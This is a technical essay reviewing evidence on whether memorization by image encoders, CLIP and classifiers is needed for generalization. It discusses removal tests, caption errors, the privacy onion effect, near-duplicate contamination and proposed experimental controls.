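Wang and colleagues conclude that removing memorized images harms segmentation more than removing random ones, even after fine-tuning. The best evidence is that removing memorized images did more harm in all eight comparisons, four on the dense tasks and four with the ImageNet probe. If the comparisons were independent and the choice of images made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256.

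These comparisons are far from independent, though. Each probe accuracy comes from an encoder that also produced a segmentation or depth score, and both tasks may have started from the same pretrained encoders. If so, there are only two independent comparisons, one for each deletion size, and both would go in the expected direction by chance one time in four.

The extra loss before fine-tuning was too large to dismiss as noise, and there is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning to remove all of it, so a small remaining effect is more likely than none. But these experiments can't establish how large it is, or whether it matters to someone who plans to fine-tune the encoder anyway. Wang and colleagues present the experiments under a heading that calls memorization "required" for downstream generalization, but even if the results are taken at face value, the encoder pretrained without the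 20,000 most memorized images kept 96% of its segmentation score.

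## When does removing the most memorized examples improve transfer?

For models trained on images with captions, removing a small number of the most memorized pairs improved accuracy on ImageNet, but removing more of them did more harm than removing random pairs. The small removals probably helped because captions can be wrong, and a model can fit a wrong caption only by memorizing it. For image encoders trained without labels, removing the most memorized images lowered performance more than removing random ones in every reported comparison.

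### CLIP and its memorization score

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) has two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors have the same length. Training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. For a batch of *N* pairs, the loss is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)],

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j* (1 if their vectors point in the same direction) and τ is a constant that controls how heavily near misses count. The loss is low when every image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other *N* − 1.

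The captions act somewhat like labels, and many are unreliable. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that automated web scraping pairs many images with irrelevant or loosely related text.

*Captured by Captions* measures memorization of such pairs with a score called CLIPMem. It starts from the alignment of an image *I* and caption *T* in a model *f*:

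A(*f*, *I*, *T*) = sim(*I*, *T*) − average sim(*I*, unrelated captions) − average sim(unrelated images, *T*).

The unrelated images and captions come from test data. If their similarities were not subtracted, a model that gave everything nearly the same vector would seem to align every pair. CLIPMem is a pair's alignment in a model *f* that trained on the pair minus its alignment in a model *g* that did not.

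The numbers in this example are invented. The first caption describes its photograph. The second, "Day Four set here. Entire Japan collection here", is a real caption from a photo-sharing site, attached to an ordinary street scene.

| Pair | Alignment with the pair in training | Alignment without it | CLIPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a basket, accurate caption | 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
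| Street scene, "Day Four set here…" | 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.10 = −0.10 | 0.60 |

The street scene is a typical image, so an encoder trained on images alone would probably not memorize it. CLIP has to memorize it because nothing in the other pairs connects that picture with that text. As with SSLMem, the researchers divide each score by the range of scores in the dataset.

### The removal test on captioned images

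The first test used COCO, which contains images of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The researchers trained *f* and *g* on 70,000 pairs each. The sets shared 65,000 pairs, and the other 5,000 in *f*'s set were the candidates for scoring. The candidates' memorization scores averaged 0.438, compared with 0.016 for the shared pairs. The researchers then deleted up to 3,200 of the most memorized pairs, retrained CLIP on the rest, and trained a linear probe on ImageNet. For comparison, they deleted the same number of pairs either at random or by choosing those with the lowest CLIP similarity between image and caption.

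On COCO, deleting up to 100 of the most memorized pairs raised probe accuracy sharply compared with deleting random pairs. Beyond 100, accuracy fell faster than with random deletion, and somewhere between 400 and 800 deletions it dropped below the level from random deletion. On 75,000 pairs from CC3M, a dataset with captions from web pages, this happened later, between 1,600 and 3,200 deletions.

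The researchers plot these accuracies without listing them, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The undamaged COCO model scored 63.11%, with a standard deviation of 0.91 points, so a gain of less than a point could be noise. It is also surprising that removing 100 of 70,000 pairs, or 0.14%, would change accuracy noticeably. The same rise and fall appeared on both datasets and in a third test described below, which is the best reason to believe the result.

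If the researchers scored only the 5,000 candidates, as their setup suggests, the 100 deleted pairs were the top 2%. The 65,000 shared pairs would then contain about 1,300 equally bad pairs, all of which stayed in the training data. In that case, we can infer little from the peak at 100 deletions about how much the model would gain from removing all the bad pairs.

Deleting the pairs with the lowest CLIP similarity also raised accuracy, but by less. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a similar method, filtering with a pretrained CLIP model, as a popular way to clean such datasets. Similarity may be a weaker signal because training hides the errors. In the table above, the two pairs have similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 in the model that trained on them, and only the comparison with *g* exposes the bad caption. *MultiMem*, by Wang and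 colleagues, reports the same pattern in a model of sound, images and text, where the most memorized examples ended up with unusually close representations. The problem would be smaller if the similarities came from a model that had not trained on the pairs.

### Wrong captions and rare pairs

*Captured by Captions* suggests that the rise and fall occurs because the top of the ranking contains two kinds of pair. Pairs with wrong or vague captions tend to score highest, and they harm the model. Atypical but valid pairs come next and help the model with rare subpopulations, as in Feldman's theory. Deleting from the top therefore removes mostly harmful pairs at first and useful ones later.

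To check whether pairs with wrong captions score high, the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidates and retrained the model. The shuffled pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586. The other pairs averaged 0.440, up from 0.438 before the shuffling, so the wrong captions barely affected how strongly the model memorized them.

The separation is far from clean, though. In the original model, with no shuffled captions, the top fifth of the candidates averaged 0.552 and the top ten averaged 0.792. Scaling makes scores from different models only roughly comparable, but many of COCO's own pairs seem to score as high as a typical shuffled one. Some of these have bad captions too, while others are presumably difficult but correct, and deleting everything above 0.55 would remove both.

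The effect doesn't require repeated training on the same examples. The researchers trained two more models for a single pass over about 7 million photographs from the YFCC100M collection, so that no photo-caption pair appeared twice. The ten most memorized pairs still had captions such as "Sent from my Palm Pre" and a note apologizing that the photographer had no time to write captions.

They also repeated the removal test with a model trained on all five of COCO's captions for each image instead of one. Accuracy peaked at about 500 deletions instead of 100. This fits their explanation, because if bad captions are rare, an image with five captions is nearly five times as likely to have at least one bad caption as an image with one. It also suggests that deleting an image can help even when some of its captions are good.

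The most direct evidence comes from a supervised model, where the researchers could control the number of wrong labels. They gave wrong labels to 200 of 5,000 candidate images from CIFAR-10, trained a small vision transformer, and ranked the candidates by an approximation of Feldman's label-based score. After deleting images from the top of the ranking and retraining, they removed the classification layer and tested the representations with an ImageNet probe. Accuracy peaked at about 200 deletions, matching the number of wrong labels. The evidence would be stronger if they had also reported how many of the first 200 deleted images had wrong labels.

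Deleting the most memorized images worked better than deleting random ones until about 3,200 images had been removed. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 may contain further outliers or labelling errors of its own. Another reason is that the comparison model, which had random images deleted, was still trained on most of the wrong labels. If *f* was trained on 45,000 images, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, deleting 3,200 at random would remove only about 14 of the 200 errors. Deleting the most memorized images also removes the other 186, and that benefit persists while the harm from losing useful images grows.

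The peak and the reversal therefore measure different things. Suppose that the first *E* deletions are all errors, that removing each one gains *b*, and that each later deletion costs *c* more than a random one. Accuracy relative to random deletion is highest at *E* deletions, and the advantage disappears at

*k* = *E* × (1 + *b*/*c*).

On COCO, the peak is at 100 deletions and the reversal is between 400 and 800, so *b*/*c* is between 3 and 7. One bad caption would therefore do as much harm as losing three to seven atypical pairs. In the flipped-label experiment, the ratio is about 15. These estimates are crude because the ranking mixes errors with useful examples, and because 3,200 deletions would remove nearly two thirds of the 5,000 scored candidates, including many with ordinary scores.

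A removal test that uses only one deletion size can be misleading. On COCO, deleting only 100 pairs would suggest that memorized examples are harmful, while deleting only 800 would suggest that they are valuable. Both results reflect the balance between errors and rare examples among the deleted pairs, which depends on how many errors the dataset contains. The reversal comes later on CC3M, as we would expect if web captions contain more errors than COCO's, but two datasets are too few to establish a trend.

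Go, Lee and Choi (2026) found in *What Does the Caption Really Say?* that filtering captions by how well they fit the image as a whole also has diminishing returns. Once the obvious mismatches are gone, stricter filtering no longer selects captions that better teach how objects, attributes and relations combine. They instead checked whether individual phrases in a caption contributed to the match. Training on the best half of the data by this measure raised the score on a test of relations between objects by 1.91 points over the full dataset, and by 1.00 over an equally large subset chosen by overall fit.

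### Why did unlabelled images show no gain?

The simplest explanation is that self-supervised training takes its target from the image itself, so there is no label or caption that could be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that outliers and atypical images, such as oddly drawn digits, had the highest SSLMem scores. If few of these images are harmful, deleting even a small number of them reduces transfer.

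*Captured by Captions* compared the two kinds of memorization by training a DINO encoder, which uses no captions, on the same COCO images. It ranked the candidates by SSLMem, once with the DINO encoder and once with CLIP's image encoder. The two lists of the 500 highest-scoring images had only 47 images (9.4%) in common, about as many as two unrelated rankings would share, since each list contains a tenth of the candidates. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that encoders trained with different self-supervised methods tend to memorize similar images, so the low overlap suggests that captions change what CLIP memorizes.

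The tests also used different deletion sizes. The smallest deletion in the image-only tests was about 2% of the training set, but on COCO the gain peaked at 0.14% and had disappeared by about 1%. If the image-only datasets contained a few dozen harmful images, the image-only tests would not have shown the benefit of deleting them.

CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet are also unusually clean, because they were built for object recognition and most of their images show a recognizable object. An uncurated collection would include blank frames, screenshots and corrupted files, some of which an encoder might memorize without learning anything useful. No study has yet tested removing images by memorization score from an uncurated collection without captions.

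Some evidence suggests that particular unlabelled images can harm contrastive learning. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, studied images that look like members of another class, such as a cat that resembles a dog. Contrastive learning groups similar images together, so an image near the boundary between two classes can end up in the wrong group and distort the representations of both. When the researchers added blends of two images to CIFAR-10, probe accuracy fell, and removing the blends restored it.

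On ordinary datasets, they found pairs of images that were fairly similar but probably from different classes and left those pairs out of the loss. The accuracies below are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | All pairs | Difficult pairs removed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.26% | 89.03% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.95% | 60.31% | 0.36 |
| STL-10 | 75.98% | 76.10% | 0.12 |
| TinyImagenet | 69.58% | 71.06% | 1.48 |

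The gains are small and reported without standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues also prove that removing difficult images lowers an upper bound on probe error if there are few such images, or if they are much more similar to other classes than ordinary images are. Otherwise, the harm from having less data outweighs the benefit of removing them.

This doesn't contradict the image-only removal test, because difficult images aren't necessarily memorized ones. A cat that resembles a dog has many near neighbours, including the dogs, so an encoder may handle it well without training on it, and its memorization score may be low, whereas a highly memorized image tends to have few neighbours of any kind. Still, Zhang and colleagues' results show that some training images don't help even when training uses no labels.

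### Sound, video and text

With more than two kinds of input, it becomes less obvious which examples count as errors. The MultiMem score extends CLIPMem to any number of inputs by adding up the similarities between all pairs of them. For an example with a sound, an image and a text, the first part of the score is

sim(sound, image) + sim(sound, text) + sim(image, text),

plus a constant that later cancels. Wang and colleagues subtract the example's similarity to unrelated examples, and then compare a model that trained on the example with one that did not.

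One video in the data shows only a dark screen, while its caption describes a man talking about fluid pressure. A model trained on video and text memorized this example more than any other. In a model that also received the soundtrack, where the man talks about fluid pressure, it ranked 36th. The second most memorized example in that model was a cartoon whose picture, voices and title were largely unrelated. So the same example can be an error for one model and reasonably informative for another, depending on what else the model receives.

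In a removal test on 8,732 short recordings of city sounds, continued training without the most memorized examples improved performance when fewer than 500 were deleted. The model got better at matching inputs to one another, at classifying the sounds, and on a separate sound dataset. Choosing the deletions by MultiMem worked best, followed by the plain sum of similarities and then by CLIPMem, which ignores the sound. Random deletion produced no clear improvement, which rules out the extra training as the cause of the gain.

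However, the dataset is an odd test of mismatched inputs. Its images are spectrograms, which are computed from the sounds, so the image and the sound always match. Any mismatch must come from the text, which is just the sound's class label, so the experiment may be closer to the flipped-label test than to one on freely collected video. Deleting the top 5% of examples partway through training also helped, but less than keeping them and adding noise to their representations.

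### Memorized exceptions to a false rule

Memorization can also do harm when every label is correct and every example is useful. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, in which memorizing some of the examples prevents the model from learning the right rule.

Suppose that 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier can learn the background faster than the shape of the animal, and the background alone gives the right answer for 90% of the examples. The exceptions are the cows on sand and the camels on grass. If the images contain no individual details, the classifier has to learn what a cow looks like to get the cows on sand right. If each image has its own details, such as a particular stone in the corner, the classifier can use them to memorize the exceptions and keep relying on the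 background for everything else.

Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with a small penalty on its weights, as the training set grows. Each input has a feature for the animal, a stronger one for the background, and many random features specific to the example. Training accuracy approaches 100% with or without the random features, but accuracy on new examples approaches 100% only without them. When the random features are present, the classifier labels almost every new example according to its background, so accuracy is about 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each animal on each background.

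They find a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. In an ordinary classifier, birds on mismatched backgrounds had higher estimated memorization scores. They then trained a classifier with a loss that gives more weight to examples that a separate model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. The memorization scores became lower and more even, and accuracy on the group of birds classified least accurately rose from 66.4% to 88.1%. On a dataset of online comments, the same method raised the lowest group accuracy only from 67.2% to 68.1%.

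Such memorization isn't always harmful. In a separate curve-fitting experiment, Bayat and colleagues added errors to the target values and varied the strength of the example-specific features. When the features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the errors, which didn't hurt its predictions on new data. When they were ten times as strong, the model relied on them so much that it learned the curve only partially. Without them, the model distorted its curve to pass through the erroneous values and generalized worst.

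A removal test would be misleading for the cows and camels. The memorized examples are the cows on sand and the camels on grass, which are the only evidence in the dataset that the background rule is wrong. Without them, the rule would fit every training example, and the classifier would keep using the background. Its accuracy on new examples would hardly change, so the exceptions would appear to have little value, even though a classifier that learned from them instead of memorizing them could get nearly every new example right.

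## Does the extra loss show that memorization is needed, or only that rare data are valuable?

The removal tests can't settle this, because deleting an image stops the retrained encoder from memorizing it and also from learning anything else from it. If unusual images were more informative than typical ones, deleting them would cause an extra loss even if memorizing them added nothing.

For one highly memorized image, there are four conceivable cases.

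| | Encoder memorizes the image | Encoder doesn't memorize the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the training set | Original encoder | No encoder in the removal tests |
| Image not in the training set | Impossible when training starts from scratch | Encoder retrained without the most memorized images |

The removal test compares an encoder that trained on an image and memorized it with one that never trained on the image. To isolate the effect of memorization, researchers would have to compare the first encoder with one that trained on the image without memorizing it.

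A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *A* be the accuracy when the unusual images are in the training set and the encoder memorizes them, *B* the accuracy when they are there but the encoder doesn't memorize them, and *C* the accuracy without them. Deleting them costs

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*).

The first term is the value of memorizing the images, and the second is the value of whatever else they teach. If deleting random images costs *R*, then

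extra loss = (*A* − *B*) + [(*B* − *C*) − *R*].

The extra loss equals the value of memorization only if removing unusual images that the encoder doesn't memorize would hurt transfer exactly as much as removing random ones.

In the ImageNet probe test with 10,000 deletions, *A* − *C* was 3.88 points and *R* was 1.39. These results don't determine how much memorization added, because that depends on how much the unusual images were worth without it. If they were worth 1.39 points, the same as random images, memorizing them added 2.49 points. If they were worth twice that, memorizing them added 1.10, and if they were worth 3.88, it added nothing.

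### Can a model learn from a unique image without memorizing it?

Someone who thinks memorization is needed could reply that *B* equals *C* for an image with no neighbours, because a model can learn from such an image only by memorizing it. In that case, memorization accounts for the entire 3.88 points.

For labels, this follows from the definition of the score. If models trained without an image label it correctly with probability *p*, and its memorization score is *m*, then models trained with it label it correctly with probability *p* + *m*. Suppose we could limit *m* to 0.2. In a ten-class problem, *p* is about 0.1 for an image with no similar images in the training set, so the model would label it correctly at most 30% of the time. If similar images raise *p* to 0.8, the same limit allows 100% accuracy. Limiting memorization therefore reduces accuracy on the unique image but not on the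 other one.

Feldman and Zhang's targeted deletion on CIFAR-100 fits this reply well. Nearly all the lost accuracy was on test images that looked like the deleted ones, as we would expect if the network had learned little from the deleted images beyond how to label them and similar images.

Some researchers doubt that learning and memorization are separable. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in their review *SoK*, call the distinction "somewhat artificial" and point out that nearest-neighbour classifiers learn entirely by storing examples. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, built networks out of small lookup tables, which can only memorize. The networks scored well above chance on tasks made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and came closer to standard methods than a single table covering the whole input, which doesn't generalize.

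But if every correct answer about a unique image counts as memorization, "memorization is necessary" means little more than that a model has to learn from examples that have no substitutes. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar objection to the label-based score. The paper compares the score to a validation set of one image, which tests whether the rest of the data is enough to predict that image's label. On this view, the score measures how unique an image is.

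Feldman and Zhang make a similar point. Networks fit nearly all their training labels, so the first term of the memorization score is close to 1 for almost every image, and the score is roughly one minus the accuracy of models trained without the image. Ranking images by how often those models misclassify them would therefore give almost the same list of images to delete.

A stronger claim, which isn't true by definition, is that some learning problems require memorization. *Datamodels* (2022) summarizes a proof by Brown and colleagues that, for certain natural distributions, a model must memorize a large fraction of its data, including data irrelevant to the task, to come close to optimal accuracy. The intuition is that a learner with only one example of a rare group can't tell which of the example's details the group shares, so it has to keep them all. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization*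 (2025) also examines whether natural learning problems require memorization or whether it is an artefact of the algorithm used.

Such proofs avoid the confound because they compare algorithms that receive the same data, but they apply to specific mathematical problems. According to Wang and colleagues, Brown and colleagues studied classification and predicting the next symbol in a sequence, so Brown's result doesn't cover encoders trained without labels.

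The reply is weaker for encoders, because SSLMem measures only how closely an encoder aligns copies of the same image. An encoder might learn how light falls on folded cloth from a photograph of a car under a tarpaulin, and this might help it with petals. Learning about folds would probably also bring copies of the photograph a little closer together, but the benefit for petals needn't be proportional to the score. In that case *B* is higher than *C*, and part of the loss from deleting the photograph has nothing to do with memorizing it.

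The similar losses on ImageNet, dishes and flowers suggest this happens. So the reply is most convincing for labelled data and least convincing for transfer, where the encoder tests were supposed to add something new.

### Most random images have substitutes

Random deletion controls for the number of images removed, but not for how replaceable they are. Feldman and Zhang suggest that random images matter less than memorized ones because most random images are easy and add nothing to accuracy.

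Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains 1,000 kinds of thing with one image each and 900 kinds with ten images each. We delete 1,000 images.

- If we delete the most memorized images, we remove all 1,000 single images, and 1,000 of the 1,900 kinds disappear.
- If we delete at random, we remove about 100 of the single images. The chance of deleting all ten images of a common kind is about one in ten billion, so about 100 kinds disappear.

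The first dataset has lost ten times as many kinds as the second. Any training method that benefits from variety would do worse on it, even one that never memorized anything. We should therefore expect an extra loss here whether or not memorization matters.

The same problem affects the comparison in which deleting one memorized ImageNet image hurt performance as much as deleting about one and a half random ones. That ratio could measure how much more variety the memorized images contain.

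### The onion effect

The removal test also seems to assume that a model retrained without the most memorized images memorizes less. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that this is only partly true for labelled images.

They measured memorization with a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in a model's training set. The attack trains many models on random halves of the data. For each image, it records the gap between a model's scores for its top two classes, then fits one bell curve to the gaps from models that trained on the image and another to the gaps from models that didn't. It then computes the gap for the model under attack and checks which curve fits better. An image is easy to attack if training on it changes the model's behaviour on it a lot, so the attack is closely related to the leave-one-out score.

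Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small models on CIFAR-10, ranked all 50,000 training images by how often the attack succeeded on them, and deleted the top 5,000. They then trained new models on the remaining 45,000 and attacked those models. The results below are for a strict version of the attack, which misclassifies only one in 10,000 images from outside the training set as training images.

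| Data available for training | Images attacked | Share of training images identified |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 images | The 45,000 least exposed | 0.1% |
| Only the 45,000 least exposed | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

The attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images after retraining, compared with the 0.1% expected if deleting the exposed images had no effect on the others. Images that had been safe became exposed once the more extreme ones were gone. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100.

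The attack still succeeded about as often as before when the researchers deleted either 5,000 random images or the 5,000 least exposed ones. A smaller training set therefore doesn't explain the result.

Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Noise in the ranking. They computed the scores twice, with 100,000 models each time. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the top 5,000 images were the same.
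- Limited capacity. Perhaps deleting memorized images frees room in the network for others. To fill that room, they added 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels, but the remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed just as exposed.
- Duplicates. The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate images from the training set.
- Deleting too many images at once. Deleting 100 images at a time and ranking the rest again after each step gave almost the same result.

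Their explanation is that an unusual image can be harder to attack when the training set contains others like it. They tested this on ten images that had no duplicates and had become much more exposed after the deletion. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the attack's advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each one produced more than half of that rise. For ten images chosen at random, the same smaller deletion raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

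So the retrained model still memorizes, but it memorizes different images. The bottom right cell of the earlier table describes only the deleted images, and the model may memorize many of the remaining images more strongly than before. A removal test therefore compares two models that memorize different images, one of them trained on less data, rather than a model that memorizes with one that doesn't.

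This could bias the test in either direction. If memorization helps, then memorizing new images may make up for some of the loss, and the test will understate how much the model depends on memorization. But if total memorization hardly falls, the loss must come mainly from the missing data.

The evidence for the onion effect comes from classifiers trained with labels on small images, and encoders may behave differently. Wang and colleagues cite the effect but don't report memorization scores for their retrained encoders. I expect some version of it in those encoders, because an image's SSLMem score also depends on which similar images are in the training set.

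### Near-duplicates and shared sources

Near-copies in the test set also inflate the value of memorization. In Feldman and Zhang's study, just under a fifth of the 1,015 CIFAR-100 pairs, or about 200, had influences above 0.4, and nearly all pairs with influences that high were near-copies or photographs taken together. With an influence of at least 0.4 each, these pairs would account for at least 80 of the roughly 238 correct answers that the network lost on the paired test images. By this estimate, near-copies explain at least a third of the targeted deletion's effect.

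Near-copies matter less for average accuracy. *Do We Train on Test Data?* found duplicates in the training set for only 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images. With a stricter standard, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted about 8% for CIFAR-10 and estimated the effect with a weighted average:

overall accuracy = 0.08 × (accuracy on near-duplicates) + 0.92 × (accuracy on the rest).

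Most classifiers get 99 to 100% of the near-duplicates right. If near-duplicates make up 8% of the examples, a classifier that scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-duplicates scores (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92 ≈ 92.4% on the rest. The near-duplicates therefore add only about 0.6 points to its overall score.

Near-duplicates are more common in CIFAR-100, where they do seem to exaggerate the value of memorization. *Do We Train on Test Data?* provides a corrected test set, ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicates with new images. *Random Label Prediction Heads* reports that suppressing memorization did less harm on ciFAIR-100 than on the original.

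ImageNet has fewer known copies. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a count of 797 validation images (1.6% of 50,000) that are also in the training set. If Wang and colleagues' 100,000 images were a random sample of the training set, they would contain copies of about 62 of these, enough to change accuracy by about 0.1 points. Exact copies can't explain an extra loss of 2.5 points. Near-copies are harder to count, but some classes contain many. In the "planetarium" class, 68% of the validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires.

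Testing on another dataset mostly avoids the problem if its images come from a different source. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) searched twelve datasets for images that are also in the ImageNet training set, using a detector tuned to miss very few of them.

| Dataset | Test images | Also in ImageNet's training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 25,250 | 1 | 0.00% |
| 102 Flowers | 6,149 | 0 | 0.00% |
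| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 137 | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 229 | 2.29% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3,669 | 58 | 1.58% |

Wang and colleagues tested transfer from ImageNet on two datasets, Food-101 and 102 Flowers, so copied test images can't explain the extra losses there. STL-10 would have been a poor choice because all its images come from ImageNet, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. The transfer tests between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are weaker evidence because those two datasets also share an image source.

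However, rare data could still be valuable even if the test set contains no copies of them. ImageNet and Food-101 both contain pizzas, hot dogs and guacamole. Deleting an unusual photograph of a pizza removes information about pizzas, even if no similar photograph is in the test set. A loss on Food-101 shows that the encoder learned something transferable from the deleted images, but not that it had to memorize them.

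### Other published objections

Arpit and colleagues (2017) used regularization to make networks worse at fitting random labels and found little effect on accuracy with the true labels. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularized networks still memorized a large share of the randomly labelled examples and still fit the true training labels almost perfectly. I think this reply is right, but it only shows that the experiment failed to eliminate memorization, not that eliminating it would have reduced accuracy.

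A large body of theory on models that fit their training data perfectly shows that, under certain conditions, they reach the best possible accuracy, so memorization can be harmless. But under the same conditions, ordinary regularized methods that don't fit the data perfectly do equally well, so these results don't show that memorization is necessary.

Bayat and colleagues object for a different reason. In their example of cows and camels, the images are valuable but memorizing them is harmful, so *B* is higher than *A* in the notation above.

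All three debates are about models trained with labels. As of December 2026, no published paper seems to test whether the extra loss for image encoders comes from memorization or from losing rare data.

### A better removal test

Better controls could rule out several of the rival explanations. Most of the changes below are straightforward, though some require many more training runs.

| Change to the test | Explanation it would exclude |
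|---|---|
| Choose control images from the same classes, with equally many close neighbours | Rare images are worth more even if the encoder doesn't memorize them, or the deletion unbalanced the classes |
| Score memorization with separate models | The list reflects accidents of one pair of encoders |
| Draw several control sets | The one control set happened to be harmless |
| Give every encoder the same number of weight updates | Encoders did worse because they trained for less time |
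| Delete several different numbers of images | The result holds only for one mixture of bad and rare images |
| Score the remaining images again after retraining | The loss came from less memorization overall, when the encoder had only switched to other images |

Matching is the most important change and the hardest. For each image on the deletion list, researchers would look for a control of the same class that is just as isolated but that the encoder memorized less. For the car under a tarpaulin, the control might be a car half buried in snow. Researchers could measure isolation by counting the training images within a fixed distance of each image in an encoder's representations. That encoder would need to be trained on other data, because memorizing an image may change which images an encoder places near it.

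With the label-based score, there may be almost no suitable controls, because the score is nearly a measure of isolation. Suitable controls should be easier to find with SSLMem, but its rankings from single pairs of encoders are unstable, so two equally isolated images may differ in score only by chance. Deleting one instead of the other would then make no difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that memorization doesn't matter.

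Researchers can fix this by scoring memorization with more encoders, as Feldman and Zhang did with classifiers. If they trained 40 encoders on random 70% subsets of the data, about 28 would be trained on any given image and about 12 would not. They should then use new encoders for the removal test.

Using several control sets would also simplify the statistics. Suppose researchers draw 19 matched sets and train one encoder with each set removed. If memorization made no difference, the encoder trained without the most memorized images would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst of the 20. Unmatched random sets are still worth including, because the gap between the two kinds of control would show how much of the original extra loss came from rarity.

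If matching halved the 2.49-point extra loss on ImageNet, detecting the remaining loss would take about seven encoders on each side, by the same power calculation as for the fine-tuning results. If matching cut the loss to a quarter, it would take about 26 on each side.

Equalizing the number of updates may make the encoder memorize the remaining images more strongly. With 20,000 of 100,000 images removed, it needs 375 passes instead of 300 to match the original number of updates, and memorization keeps rising with more passes. It would be best to run the test with both 300 and 375 passes and report the new memorization scores for each.

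If the extra loss disappeared with matched controls, rarity would be enough to explain the original result. If it persisted and total memorization had fallen, the evidence that memorization is needed would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because two images with equally many neighbours can differ in how useful they are for training. The only way to remove that doubt is to keep the same images in the training set and stop the encoder from memorizing them.

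## What happens when the examples stay and memorization is held down?

In the experiments below, researchers keep the unusual examples in the training set and try to stop the model from memorizing them, which the removal tests did not do. Two methods for image encoders lowered both memorization and accuracy, but they also interfered with ordinary learning. Accuracy rose when researchers reduced memorization in CLIP and in classifiers trained with some wrong labels.

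### Penalizing alignment

Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss of a masked autoencoder. For an image *x*, the new loss is

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss − λ × L(*f*, *x*),

where L(*f*, *x*) is the alignment loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, training now pushes augmented copies of the image apart. This raises the alignment loss on training images, so an encoder that trained on an image has less of an advantage over one that didn't, and SSLMem falls.

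Wang and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with different values of λ. As λ rose, both memorization and linear-probe accuracy fell. They conclude that limiting an encoder's capacity to memorize makes it perform worse.

However, the penalty acts on all alignment, and a good encoder needs alignment even on ordinary images. In the earlier invented example, the ordinary car had an alignment loss of 0.30 with the image in training and 0.34 without it, while the car under a tarpaulin had 0.34 and 0.90. An intervention aimed at memorization would raise the second car's loss from 0.34 towards 0.90 and leave the first car's almost unchanged, but this penalty raises both. A strong enough penalty makes every encoder place the copies of every image far apart. SSLMem is then close to zero, but the representations are poor for reasons unrelated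 to memorization.

Masking also gives the encoder an easy way to satisfy the penalty. Two masked copies of an image show different patches, so the encoder can separate them by recording which patches it received. That information is useless for classification. Wang and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier work in which better alignment improved transfer. Worse alignment could therefore explain the lower accuracy without any role for memorization.

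A more selective penalty would use a reference encoder *g* that never trained on the image:

λ × max(0, L(*g*, *x*) − L(*f*, *x*)).

This would be 0.04λ for the ordinary car and 0.56λ for the car under the tarpaulin before training adjusts to it. Two reference encoders, each trained on half the data, could cover every image.

### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the trained model. At privacy level ε, adding or removing an example changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a lower ε sets a stricter limit. The usual training method caps the length of each example's gradient, then adds random noise to each update.

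Wang and colleagues trained masked autoencoders this way for 1,000 passes over CIFAR-10.

| Privacy level ε | SSLMem | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.307 | 69.40% |
| 20 | 0.182 | 54.22% |
| 8 | 0.107 | 33.66% |

At the strictest setting, memorization falls by 65% and accuracy by about 36 points. The researchers see this as another sign that self-supervised learning performs worse without memorization.

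The size of the drop is a reason to doubt that lost memorization alone caused it. CIFAR-10 consists mostly of ordinary pictures, and an encoder that had lost only its memory of unusual images should still tell ordinary cars from ordinary frogs. The noise goes into every update, so it could also impair what the encoder learns about common images.

The removal tests give a rough idea of how much of the loss from private training could be due to reduced memorization. If an unusual image is of any use without being memorized, failing to memorize it does less harm than deleting it. Deleting the 20,000 most memorized ImageNet images caused a loss of 9.3 points, about a quarter of the loss from private training. The comparison is loose because the datasets and encoders differ, and because private training reduces memorization of all images, not just the most memorized ones.

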